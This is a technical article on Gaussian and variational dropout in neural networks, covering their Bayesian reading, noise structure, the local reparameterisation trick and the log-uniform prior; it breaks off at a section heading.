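# Gaussian dropout, variational dropout and the role of a prior on the weights

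## Dropout noise, priors and variational inference

Dropout is a method of training artificial neural networks that adds random noise to the network's internal signals at every training step but not after training. The original form sets randomly chosen signals to zero. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each signal by a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 1. Both were introduced to reduce overfitting, the tendency of large networks to fit chance patterns in their training data. Both were later given a Bayesian interpretation, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and describes them with one probability distribution before the data are seen, the prior, and another afterwards, the posterior. Gaussian dropout can be used without specifying a prior, which raises the question of what a prior would add.

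### One layer and its noise

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers aᵢ, the activations of the layer below, and computes for each of its own units j a weighted sum

bⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢθᵢⱼ

to which it adds a constant (the bias) before applying a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The numbers θᵢⱼ are the weights. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each lower a loss, the measure of how badly the network's predictions fit the training examples.

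A network with many weights and few examples can lower that loss by fitting patterns that exist only in the sample. As a remedy, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues proposed omitting a random half of the units on each training case in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). A unit that helps only alongside particular other units stops helping when those are missing, so training favours features that are useful in many combinations.

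Bernoulli dropout omits each unit independently with probability p, the dropout rate. In the form that most software now uses, it multiplies the activation aᵢ by noise ξᵢ, which equals 0 with probability p and 1/(1−p) otherwise. At p = 0.2, for example, an activation becomes 0 one time in five and otherwise grows by a quarter. The factor 1/(1−p) keeps the average of ξᵢ at 1, so the weighted sum bⱼ has the same expected value with noise as without, and the network can run at test time without noise and without rescaling its weights.

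*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest early account of the method. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the best earlier error for a plain network without dropout was about 1.60%. Dropout reduced this to 1.35%, and a dropout network with more than 65 million weights, a different nonlinearity and a cap on the size of its weights reached 0.95%. The paper also compares the noise-free shortcut used at test time with the more faithful procedure of sampling many noisy networks and averaging their predictions. Averaging needed about 50 samples to match the shortcut and was only marginally better with more.

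Dropout helps only when there is overfitting to prevent. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the amount of MNIST data, they saw no gain at 100 or 500 examples, where the network could memorise the data despite the noise. With more data, the gain grew up to a point and then declined. Large language models are mostly beyond that point, because their pretraining usually passes over an enormous body of text once. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and the models without it did better on every measure of capability. They still used dropout for fine-tuning, which goes over a small data set several times.

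### Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance

The variance of Bernoulli noise follows in one line. The underlying coin flip has variance p(1−p), and the scaling by 1/(1−p) divides this by (1−p)², which leaves p/(1−p). Gaussian dropout keeps the mean and variance and changes the shape of the distribution:

ξᵢ ~ N(1, α), with α = p/(1−p).

The noise level α is thus the dropout rate in other units.

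| Dropout rate p | Probability of keeping a unit | Noise level α | Standard deviation √α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 |

The meaning of p varies between sources. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of *keeping* a unit, so their formula for the matching variance is (1−p)/p. Software libraries mostly use the opposite convention. PyTorch's *Dropout* defines p as the probability of zeroing an element, and Keras' *GaussianDropout* layer takes a drop rate and sets the standard deviation to the square root of rate/(1−rate). The two conventions agree only at 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues recommend 0.8 for real-valued inputs, which means a dropout rate of 0.2 and α = 0.25. Putting 0.8 into p/(1−p) would instead give α = 4, sixteen times the intended variance.

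Bernoulli noise never flips the sign of an activation, whereas Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance does so about 16% of the time when α = 1. However, each unit in the next layer receives a sum over many inputs. Under either kind of noise, that sum has mean Σᵢ aᵢθᵢⱼ and variance α Σᵢ aᵢ²θᵢⱼ², and by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian even when the individual noise values are not. *Fast dropout training* (Wang and Manning, 2013) sped up training by sampling directly from this Gaussian approximation.

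Replacing Bernoulli noise with Gaussian noise of the same variance did not increase the error in experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, who used ten random seeds for each setting. On MNIST, the error was 0.95% with Gaussian noise and 1.08% with Bernoulli noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the errors were 12.5% and 12.6%, a difference no larger than the stated margin of error.

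### Priors, posteriors and weight decay

So far nothing has required a probability distribution over weights. The Bayesian account begins with one, the prior p(w), which states how plausible each setting of the weights w is before the data arrive. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

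The denominator p(D), the marginal likelihood, is the constant that makes the posterior's total probability 1. A density with an infinite integral has no such constant, and statisticians call it improper. The simplest example is a density that is constant over the whole real line.

Minimising the usual training loss alone gives the maximum likelihood weights, because cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood for classification and squared error is the negative log-likelihood for Gaussian outputs, up to constants. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate brings in a prior without computing the whole posterior distribution. It is the single most probable setting of the weights under the posterior, and since p(D) does not depend on w, it maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w).

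Now suppose the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Its logarithm is −w²/(2s²) plus a constant, so the MAP estimate minimises

loss + (1/(2s²)) Σ w².

This is weight decay, one of the oldest and most common regularisers. At every step, the extra term shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. According to *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020), a decay coefficient λ corresponds to a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ when the loss is summed over examples. Many implementations average the loss instead, so the same coefficient implies a narrower prior as the data set grows. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) note in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that a Laplace prior yields a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. A constant prior gives no penalty, so maximum likelihood can be seen as MAP estimation under an improper prior.

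### Variational inference and the lower bound

A MAP estimate is a single point, so it doesn't show how uncertain the weights are. The full posterior does, but computing it requires p(D), which for a neural network is an integral over thousands or millions of weights that nobody can compute exactly. Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation that searches a manageable family of distributions q(w), such as independent Gaussians, for the member closest to the posterior.

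The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log( q(w)/p(w) ) dw,

which is zero when q and p coincide and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric in its two arguments. Written out for the posterior, it contains the very quantity p(D) that was out of reach, but only as an additive constant. Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

log p(D) = E_q log p(D | w) − KL(q ‖ p(w)) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D)),

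where E_q denotes the average over weights from q. The left side does not change with q, and the last divergence cannot be negative. The other two terms on the right therefore never add up to more than log p(D), and raising their sum must shrink the distance between q and the posterior. That sum is the variational lower bound:

L(q) = E_q log p(D | w) − KL(q ‖ p(w)).

The average is the expected log-likelihood, which is higher when the model fits the data better under noisy weights. The prior appears only in the prior term, which is the divergence from q to the prior.

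A single weight shows what the prior term can do. Let q be Gaussian with mean θ and variance σ², and let the prior be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Then the prior term is

½ [ (θ² + σ²)/s² − 1 − log(σ²/s²) ].

With s² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and θ = 1, the prior term is about 0.82. Moving θ to 0 lowers it by exactly 0.5, the same amount by which the weight decay penalty θ²/(2s²) falls. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) accordingly describes the prior term under a Gaussian prior as a form of weight decay on the means. The term also grows without limit as σ² shrinks to zero, which keeps q from collapsing to a single point.

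Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by noise, which has the same effect on the product aᵢθᵢⱼ as multiplying the weight by that noise, so each weight becomes a random variable with distribution N(θ, αθ²). Each training step then follows the gradient of the log-likelihood at one random draw of the weights, and on average this is the gradient of the expected log-likelihood. Plain Gaussian dropout, with α fixed in advance and no weight decay, therefore maximises the expected log-likelihood term of a variational lower bound but omits the prior term.

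### Three ways to need a prior

Whether that absence matters depends on what one means by needing a prior. The claim may concern the trained weights. Calculus decides this version, because a prior affects training at fixed α only if the prior term changes as θ changes. A term can be large and still have no slope in θ. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, required exactly this of their prior, and the requirement led them to the log-uniform prior, under which log|w| is uniform. If training also adjusts α, a term that was flat in θ may well have a slope in α, and then leaving it out changes the result. With other priors the term matters from the start. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, read Bernoulli dropout *together with* weight decay as variational inference. Their prior is Gaussian, their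 prior term reduces approximately to a penalty on squared weights, and removing it would mean training a different network. (Their p, too, is the probability of keeping a unit.)

The Bayesian interpretation requires a proper posterior, which means that the marginal likelihood p(D) must be finite (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018, *Variational Bayesian dropout*). The trained weights can't show whether this condition holds, since two priors can lead to the same weights while only one of them supports the interpretation. For classification, a proper prior guarantees a finite p(D) because the likelihood never exceeds 1. An improper prior may or may not satisfy the condition, though some well-known ones do. When the condition fails, the variational lower bound is no longer valid and the spread of the approximate posterior q loses its usual meaning as uncertainty about the weights, though the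 network may classify images as well as before. Hron and colleagues argue that the log-uniform prior fails the condition. In response, Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, use a proper Gaussian prior and fit its variance separately for each weight. At fixed α, their training objective is the same as that of Gaussian dropout.

The remaining version of the claim concerns performance on new data, which only experiments can test. The most recent evidence suggests that the choice among ordinary priors matters little. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained image classifiers on three data sets under Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, using several methods of approximate inference. Within each method, the curves for the different priors largely overlapped.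 The choice of method and the temperature, a setting that artificially sharpens the posterior, mattered more. But all four priors are proper and none of the methods was dropout, so the result is evidence about which prior to use and hardly any evidence about whether to use one.

Many dropout experiments contain an implicit prior on the weights. In the MNIST tests of Srivastava and colleagues, a three-layer dropout network had an error of 1.25%, which fell to 1.06% when they capped the length of the vector of weights entering each unit. A hard cap is equivalent to MAP estimation under a prior that is uniform inside a ball and zero outside it. Only the 1.25% is therefore evidence about noise on its own, since the 1.06%, like any dropout result that relies on weight decay, also depends on a prior.

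## Gaussian noise on activations as a distribution over weights

The step from noise on a layer's inputs to random weights is a regrouping of one sum:

bⱼ = Σᵢ (aᵢξᵢ) θᵢⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ (ξᵢθᵢⱼ).

In the second form a clean input meets a random weight wᵢⱼ = ξᵢθᵢⱼ. This is a N(1, α) variable times a constant, so

wᵢⱼ ~ N(θᵢⱼ, αθᵢⱼ²).

The standard deviation is √α·|θ|, a fixed fraction of the weight's size. At α = 0.25, a weight of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a weight of −1 has one of 0.5. Both change sign in about 2% of draws. A weight of zero has no noise.

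This is a restricted family of approximate posteriors. An ordinary Gaussian approximation has two free parameters per weight, a mean and a variance. Here the mean determines the variance once α is set, so q can't describe a weight whose mean is near zero but whose variance is large. The restriction comes from fixing α, not from the multiplication. Kingma and colleagues point out that any Gaussian with a nonzero mean can be written in the multiplicative form if each weight has its own α, equal to σ²/θ². They credit Wang and Manning's *Fast dropout training* with the idea of reading dropout noise as uncertainty about the weights. Kingma and colleagues turned that idea into a variational method with a stated prior and a noise level that training can adjust.

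### Shared and independent noise

The distribution of a single weight doesn't determine how the weights vary together. In the regrouped sum above, the same ξᵢ multiplies every weight that leaves input i. Multiplying activations by noise, as Srivastava and colleagues did and as the Keras layer does, produces this shared noise. The alternative is independent noise, with a separate ξᵢⱼ for each weight.

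Each weight taken alone follows N(θ, αθ²) in both versions. Each output taken alone is also the same in both, because it is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, one per input:

bⱼ ~ N( Σᵢ aᵢθᵢⱼ , α Σᵢ aᵢ²θᵢⱼ² ).

With two inputs a = (1, 2), weights (0.5, −1) into the first output and α = 0.25, the first output has mean 1·0.5 + 2·(−1) = −1.5 and variance 0.25·(1·0.25 + 4·1) = 1.0625. A second output with weights (1, 1) has mean 3 and variance 0.25·(1 + 4) = 1.25.

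The versions differ in how the two outputs move together. Under shared noise, a high draw of ξ₂ raises the second output and lowers the first, since the weights on that input have opposite signs. In general the covariance is

Cov(bⱼ, bₖ) = α Σᵢ aᵢ²θᵢⱼθᵢₖ,

which here equals 0.25·(1·0.5·1 + 4·(−1)·1) = −0.875, a correlation of about −0.76. Under independent noise the two outputs have no random numbers in common, and the covariance is zero.

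| Quantity in the example | Shared noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of b₁ | 1.0625 | 1.0625 |
| Variance of b₂ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Covariance of b₁ and b₂ | −0.875 | 0 |
| Variance of b₁ − b₂ | 4.0625 | 2.3125 |

Whether the covariance affects training depends on how the outputs are used. If the layer is the last one and the loss is a squared error summed over outputs, the average loss depends on each output separately, so the two versions have the same training objective. They also coincide when there is only one output. Most classifiers, however, use a softmax function to turn the outputs into class probabilities, which depend only on the differences between outputs. If b₁ and b₂ are the scores of two classes, b₁ − b₂ has the same mean in both versions but a larger variance under shared noise. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of this difference, so the average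 loss in this example is higher under shared noise. It could be lower with weights of equal sign.

The two versions also differ in which networks are equivalent. Adding 10 to both weights that leave the first input doesn't change the predictions of the noise-free softmax classifier, because the addition cancels in b₁ − b₂. It also cancels under shared noise, but under independent noise it raises the variance of the difference from 2.3 to 59.8. Only training with independent noise would therefore discourage such a shift. In a network with more layers, the covariance between outputs affects the inputs to every later layer. The two procedures are thus different models, even though each weight and each output has the same marginal distribution in both.

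For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, shared noise uses 1,000 random numbers and independent noise uses a million. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) writes the shared version as W = diag(ξ)Θ, where each row of W holds the weights that leave one input. The entries within a column are independent, but a single random number scales each row, so the row can vary only along a line. This degenerate distribution causes difficulties for the prior term. Kingma and colleagues treated only the row scales as uncertain in the shared version and estimated θ by maximum likelihood, so θ is an ordinary model parameter. In their independent version, θ is the mean of the approximate posterior.

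Bernoulli noise can also be applied to either activations or weights. DropConnect zeroes individual weights instead of whole activations. *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* (2018) describes weight noise in general as activation noise with a separately sampled mask for each unit of the next layer.

There is some disagreement about whether the covariance is desirable. *Continuous Dropout* (2019) treats covariance between output units as a sign of co-adaptation, the reliance of units on one another that dropout should discourage. It proposes choosing the variance of the Gaussian noise to balance this covariance against the diversity that noise creates. But the noise level α multiplies the variances and the covariances alike, so the correlation between two outputs stays at −0.76 in the example whatever the value of α, and only independent noise removes it.

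### Sampling the outputs instead of the weights

Independent noise seems to need much more computation, since it takes a random number for every weight. Sampling the outputs instead of the weights avoids this. Wang and Manning did so for Bernoulli noise in *Fast dropout training*, with an order-of-magnitude speedup. Their procedure draws each output separately and so ignores the covariance between outputs. With Gaussian noise, it samples the independent version exactly but only approximates the shared one. Kingma and colleagues named the general technique the local reparameterisation trick and showed that it also makes training steps less erratic.

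The gradient of each training step, though unbiased (right on average), depends on the random noise and on the minibatch, a small random selection of examples. It therefore scatters around the true gradient, and too much scatter slows training down. The simplest procedure draws one set of weights and runs the whole minibatch through it. Suppose that the gradient from one example has variance v, and that the gradients from two examples have covariance c because both examples met the same random weights. The average over M examples then has variance

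v/M + ((M − 1)/M)·c.

A larger minibatch shrinks the first term but barely changes the second. If c is only 1% of v, a minibatch of 1,000 gives a variance of about 0.011v, eleven times what it would be if c were zero.

Drawing the weights separately for each example makes c zero. This is valid because the expected log-likelihood is a sum of one expectation per example, and each can be estimated with its own draw. Ordinary dropout already does this, drawing new noise for each activation of each example. With independent noise on each weight of a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, however, it requires a million random numbers per example. It also replaces one large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very efficiently, with M small ones.

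The local reparameterisation trick gets the same result more cheaply. The weights influence the loss only through the outputs, and the distribution of the outputs is known. So for each example the program draws

bⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢθᵢⱼ + √(α Σᵢ aᵢ²θᵢⱼ²) · ζⱼ, with ζⱼ ~ N(0, 1),

which takes 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. The first output in the example becomes −1.5 + 1.03ζ. The sampled outputs pass through the nonlinearity and become the inputs of the next layer, where the program repeats the procedure.

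One might expect this to match the scatter of separately drawn weights, since the outputs have the same distribution. In fact the scatter is smaller. The gradient for a weight is the gradient for the output times ∂b/∂θᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with θᵢ, and this second factor depends on what the program sampled. If it drew weights as wᵢ = θᵢ(1 + √α·εᵢ), with εᵢ a standard Gaussian variable, then

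∂b/∂θᵢ = aᵢ(1 + √α·εᵢ).

If it drew the output directly, then

∂b/∂θᵢ = aᵢ + √α · aᵢ²θᵢζ / √(Σₖ aₖ²θₖ²).

For the first weight in the example, the two factors are 1 + 0.5ε₁ and 1 + 0.12ζ. The random part is four times smaller in the second because ε₁ contributes only 6% of the variance of the output, so most of its variation doesn't affect the loss but still multiplies the gradient. The second input contributes most of the output's variance, and the factors for its weight, 2 + ε₂ and 2 − 0.97ζ, are nearly equally noisy. In a layer with a thousand inputs of similar importance, each input contributes an even smaller share of the variance than the first one does here, so the noise falls by more for every weight.

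Among all the draws of ε₁ and ε₂ that lead to a given output, ε₁ averages 0.24ζ, so the factor 1 + 0.5ε₁ averages exactly 1 + 0.12ζ. Sampling the output therefore gives the same gradient as sampling the weights and averaging over all the draws that lead to that output. This averaging, called Rao–Blackwellisation, never changes the mean of an estimate and never raises its variance. Kingma and colleagues gave a variance argument for the posterior variances of the weights, and Lam, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellised Reparameterisation Gradients*, proved the general result for linear layers with independent Gaussian weights.

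Shared noise does not give this additional gain, because drawing separate weights for each example already takes only one random number per input and is the same procedure as multiplying the activations by noise. Kingma and colleagues could therefore describe ordinary Gaussian dropout as a local reparameterisation of the shared-noise posterior.

### Measurements of variance and speed

Kingma and colleagues measured the effect on a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST with independent noise. They compared gradients from minibatches of 1,000 examples with the gradient from the full training set after 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the test error was 3%, and after 100 epochs, when it was 1.3%. The table gives the average variance.

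| How the noise was drawn | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| One weight draw per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Outputs drawn directly | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Giving each example its own weights removed 71% of the variance of the top-layer gradients after 10 epochs but only 40% after 100, so the covariance between examples matters most early in training. Drawing the outputs directly cut the variance by a further factor of about two at both points. After 100 epochs, the variance was still about twenty times as high with the best noisy method as with no noise (last row), because by then the network fitted the training data well and the choice of examples added little variance.

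Under shared noise, the corresponding variances for ordinary Gaussian dropout were 29,000 and 5,800 in the top layer and 880 and 530 in the bottom layer, roughly four to five times those of the best independent-noise method. The type of noise may not explain all of this gap, because the trained networks also differed, and the gradients of the shared-noise networks were more variable even without noise.

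The speed result needs a similar qualification. An epoch took 7.4 seconds with the local reparameterisation trick and 1,635 seconds, about 220 times as long, with a separate weight matrix for each example. But few people would use the slower method in practice. The usual alternative, one weight draw per minibatch, takes less computation per step than the trick, which needs one matrix multiplication for the means and another for the variances. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, found that layers using the trick took twice as long as the original layers. The trick can therefore save time over the usual alternative only by needing fewer steps.

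There is evidence that it does, at least for large minibatches. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) measured gradient variance under Gaussian multiplicative noise with α = 1 for minibatches of one to about 8,000 examples. With one weight draw per minibatch, the variance stopped falling between 100 and 1,000 examples, as the formula with c predicts. With the local reparameterisation trick it kept falling in proportion to 1/M. The paper's own method, flipout, also draws the weights once per minibatch but randomly changes the signs of the noise differently for each example, which removes most of the covariance. In training a fully connected Bayesian network with minibatches of 8,192, flipout needed about a third as many steps as one draw per minibatch, and the local reparameterisation trick performed comparably. Flipout doubles the computation per step, so the speedup was about 1.5,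 far below 220.

### Layers that reuse their weights

Drawing outputs is equivalent to drawing weights only if the outputs are independent given the inputs. In a convolutional layer they are not, even with a separate noise value for each weight, because the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. A single random weight therefore affects many outputs. The covariance between the outputs at positions u and v is α Σᵢ aᵤᵢaᵥᵢθᵢ². If two positions both have the inputs (1, 2) from the example, a random filter gives them identical outputs, whereas drawing each output separately from N(−1.5, 1.0625) gives two independent values.

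Wen and colleagues left the local reparameterisation trick out of their training comparison for a convolutional network because its gradients would be biased. Molchanov and colleagues did apply it to convolutional layers, with the correct variance for each output but no covariance between outputs. This noise is workable, but it amounts to drawing a fresh filter at each position rather than sampling one set of weights from q. Lam and colleagues keep the covariance. Their estimator draws the weights as usual, then averages the gradient over all the draws that would have produced the same outputs, which requires solving a least-squares problem during each backward pass.

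## The log-uniform prior and why it does not penalise the weights

With independent noise, Gaussian dropout already has two of the three parts of a variational method: an approximate posterior, N(θ, αθ²) for each weight, and an efficient way to follow the gradient of the expected log-likelihood. The missing part is a prior, and Kingma and colleagues chose the one that would leave dropout training unchanged.

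### The requirement on the prior term

At fixed α, dropout training maximises only the expected log-likelihood, whereas variational inference also subtracts the prior term. The two objectives are equivalent for every data set only if the prior term is constant in θ. Otherwise, its gradient would move the weights away from where dropout alone would put them. Hron and colleagues say the aim was an algorithm that does not shrink the weights and has Gaussian dropout as its only regulariser.

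Independence from θ is a condition for reproducing dropout. Bayesian inference doesn't require it, and the usual Gaussian prior violates it. The condition is easy to mistake for a general requirement, and *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* (2025) calls it "the necessary condition" on a prior for a dropout posterior. Researchers have also used it to choose priors for new models. Coscia, Welling and colleagues (2025), in *BARNN*, looked for a prior that met it when they built Bayesian versions of recurrent networks. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, chose another such prior for fine-tuning language models with a small set of noisy weights.

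### How θ cancels

Write a weight as w = θε, with ε ~ N(1, α) and θ not zero. The negative of the prior term splits into two parts:

−KL(q ‖ p) = H(q) + E_q log p(w).

Here H(q) = −E_q log q(w) is the entropy of q, which grows as q spreads out. Multiplying a random variable by θ stretches its distribution by a factor |θ| and lowers its density by the same factor, so

H(q) = H(ε) + log|θ|.

The log-uniform prior has density c/|w|. Since log|w| = log|θ| + log|ε|, its average log-density is

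E_q log p(w) = log c − log|θ| − E log|ε|.

In the sum of the two parts, log|θ| cancels. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance α is ½ log(2πeα), which leaves

−KL(q ‖ p) = ½ log α − E log|ε| + C,

where C collects the constants. Nothing on the right contains θ. The cancellation uses only the multiplicative form of the noise, and Kingma and colleagues stated it for any continuous noise distribution. It does not cover Bernoulli noise, which sets a weight to exactly zero with positive probability, where 1/|w| is infinite.

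The table compares the log-uniform prior with two others to show the effect of the cancellation. It gives the change in the prior term relative to its value at θ = 1, with α = 0.25. Positive numbers are penalties.

| Weight mean θ | Constant prior | Gaussian prior, variance 1 | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.30 | +1.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.69 | +0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.69 | +1.18 | 0 |

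Under a constant prior, the lower bound rewards larger weights without limit, even though the same prior adds no penalty in MAP estimation. This happens because multiplicative noise grows with the weight, entropy grows with the noise, and the bound rewards entropy. A Gaussian prior stops this growth, but with α = 0.25 and a prior variance of 1, it pulls a weight of 0.1 up towards about 0.89. The log-uniform prior favours small weights by exactly the amount needed to offset the reward for entropy.

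The same result is visible on a logarithmic scale. Changing θ shifts the distribution of log|w| without altering its shape, and the shift makes no difference because the prior is uniform in log|w|.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, confirmed the cancellation by another route. They derived an exact expression for the divergence from any Gaussian N(μ, σ²) to the log-uniform prior and found that it depends on μ and σ only through u = μ²/(2σ²). For a dropout posterior, u equals 1/(2α), and θ disappears. (The paper prints 1/α, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

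The formula also shows that the divergence increases with u, so if σ stays fixed while |μ| grows, the prior term grows too and pulls the mean towards zero. The log-uniform prior leaves θ unpenalised only when the noise stays proportional to the weight, as it does in Gaussian dropout with fixed α.

### Whether another prior would do

Kingma and colleagues also stated that the log-uniform prior is the only one consistent with dropout. Molchanov and colleagues repeated the statement, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, presented it as a formal proposition, crediting the original paper. The original argument takes two sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

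1. The prior is a fixed density p(w), which does not change with θ.
2. The approximate posterior is a distribution over the weights with mean θ, so its entropy contributes log|θ| to the lower bound.
3. The prior must cancel log|θ| at every θ, and a term −log|w| in its log-density does so exactly.
4. Any further term in w would have an average that varies with θ.

The argument applies only to fixed priors. Kharitonov and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reproduce Gaussian dropout with a Gaussian prior whose variance they fit to each weight, and the priors in *BARNN* and *BaLoRA* contain θ explicitly. These priors change with the weights, so they do not refute the argument.

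The premise about the entropy holds for independent noise but fails for shared noise. With shared noise, only the scale sᵢ ~ N(1, α) of each input is uncertain, so the prior term compares N(1, α) with a prior on sᵢ. This term does not depend on θ for any choice of that prior, so requiring independence from θ does not single out the log-uniform prior. Ordinary Gaussian dropout uses shared noise, so it is compatible with the log-uniform prior on sᵢ but does not imply it.

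Kingma and colleagues asserted the last premise without proving it. Let g(w) be the further term, so that

log p(w) = log c − log|w| + g(w).

The requirement then becomes that E g(θε) is the same for every θ. A constant g satisfies this, but a varying g could too if its variation averages out over the noise. Suppose ε is positive and log ε is uniformly distributed over an interval of length L. If g oscillates in log|w| with period L, every average covers exactly one cycle and so is the same for every θ. The log-uniform prior is therefore not the only prior that meets the requirement for multiplicative noise in general.

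For Gaussian noise, if E g(θε) is the same for every θ, then so is g(θ), at least when g is continuous and bounded. The proof is short if the same prior has to work at every noise level. As α shrinks to zero, ε concentrates at 1 and E g(θε) approaches g(θ), so g(θ) must be the same for every θ. At a single fixed α, averaging over the noise multiplies an oscillation of frequency ω in log|w| by E|ε|^(iω). For ε ~ N(1, α) this factor is never zero, so the noise can weaken an oscillation but cannot remove it.

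### Significant digits

The log-uniform prior has no preferred scale. It gives the range from 0.01 to 0.02 the same probability as the range from 100 to 200. Since there are infinitely many such ranges, the total is infinite and the prior is improper. Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, show that the same prior results from a Gaussian whose standard deviation is log-uniform. Kharitonov and colleagues obtain it as a limit of Student-t distributions, which resemble Gaussians with heavier tails.

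The floating-point numbers that computers use have nearly the same property. Each consists of a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that places the point. The common 32-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. It can represent 2²³ numbers, about 8.4 million, between 1 and 2, and just as many between 2 and 4 or between 1/1024 and 1/512. Random bit patterns are therefore approximately log-uniform over a finite range. Kingma and colleagues give this range as 2⁻⁸ to 2⁸, which confuses the number of exponent bits with the exponent. Louizos and colleagues give the actual limits, about 10⁻³⁸ and 10³⁸.

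The connection to variational inference comes from the minimum description length principle, which ranks models by the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the training targets, counting both the model and its errors. Louizos and colleagues explain that the expected log-likelihood corresponds to the bits needed for the errors and the prior term to the bits needed for the weights, provided that sender and receiver have agreed on the prior. A noisy weight takes fewer bits than a precise one because the sender need not specify digits that the noise would scramble.

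Under the log-uniform prior, the number of bits needed to send a weight depends on how many significant digits it has. This number can be calculated if the prior is restricted to the range of the 32-bit format. A weight with 10% noise (α = 0.01) takes about 9.7 bits: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent and less than 1 for the significand. Reducing the noise to 1% (α = 0.0001) adds one decimal digit, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits. The figures are the same for a weight of 0.00123 as for one of 1,230. Under a constant prior, the number of bits would depend instead on the number of decimal places. With 10% noise, the larger weight would then take far fewer bits, since its noise has a standard deviation of 123.

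Kingma and colleagues therefore interpret the prior term as regularising the number of significant digits that q stores for each weight, and a fixed α as a fixed limit on that number. At fixed α, however, the noise sets this limit. The prior term penalises each digit, but the number of digits is already fixed, so the penalty is the same for every θ and can influence training only if α can change.

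Louizos and colleagues applied this idea with learned noise. They placed the log-uniform prior on scales shared by groups of weights, trained the network, and averaged the posterior variance over each weight matrix to find how many significant bits it needed. Adding 3 exponent bits and 1 sign bit gave a storage format for the layer, usually with far fewer than 32 bits per weight. Hron and colleagues object that description-length arguments cannot explain results obtained with this prior, because the true posterior is improper.

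### Training at a fixed noise level

Suppose that two programs train the same network from the same starting weights, with the same minibatches, the same random numbers and α = 0.25. One maximises the expected log-likelihood, and the other also subtracts the prior term for the log-uniform prior. With α fixed, that term is a constant, so both programs compute the same gradient for θ at every step and finish with the same weights and test error. Only the reported value of the lower bound differs, and the difference is meaningless because the constant C is arbitrary for an improper prior.

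The log-uniform prior therefore cannot prevent overfitting in Gaussian dropout with fixed α, although Liu and colleagues write that "the log-uniform prior endows Gaussian dropout with the regularization capacity". The program regularises exactly as well without the prior, so any protection against overfitting must come from the noise inside the expected log-likelihood, which is the same in both cases.

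The way in which Kingma and colleagues found the prior leads to the same conclusion. They started from the algorithm and solved for the prior that would leave it unchanged, a method that works for other algorithms too. Suppose that the standard practice had been Gaussian dropout with a weight decay penalty λθ²/2. Since E w² = (1 + α)θ², the prior density

p(w) ∝ (1/|w|) · exp( −λw² / (2(1 + α)) )

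reproduces that objective exactly. Its existence would not show that weight decay helps, and the log-uniform prior does not show that leaving it out is right. Kingma and colleagues describe their derivation as "a firm Bayesian justification for dropout training". What it establishes is consistency: if someone held this prior and used this family of approximate posteriors, dropout would be the resulting procedure.

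An independent reason to expect log-uniform weights would strengthen the derivation. The floating-point format is the obvious candidate, but a log-uniform prior over its range poorly describes what anyone believes about a network before training. Computers use the format to store numbers of any kind, and its range is far wider than networks need. According to Louizos and colleagues, network parameters usually lie between −10 and 10. A log-uniform prior over the range of the 32-bit format puts about 49% of its probability on weights larger than 10 in absolute value, and only about 5% on absolute values between 0.001 and 10.

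## Why the log-uniform prior gives no valid posterior

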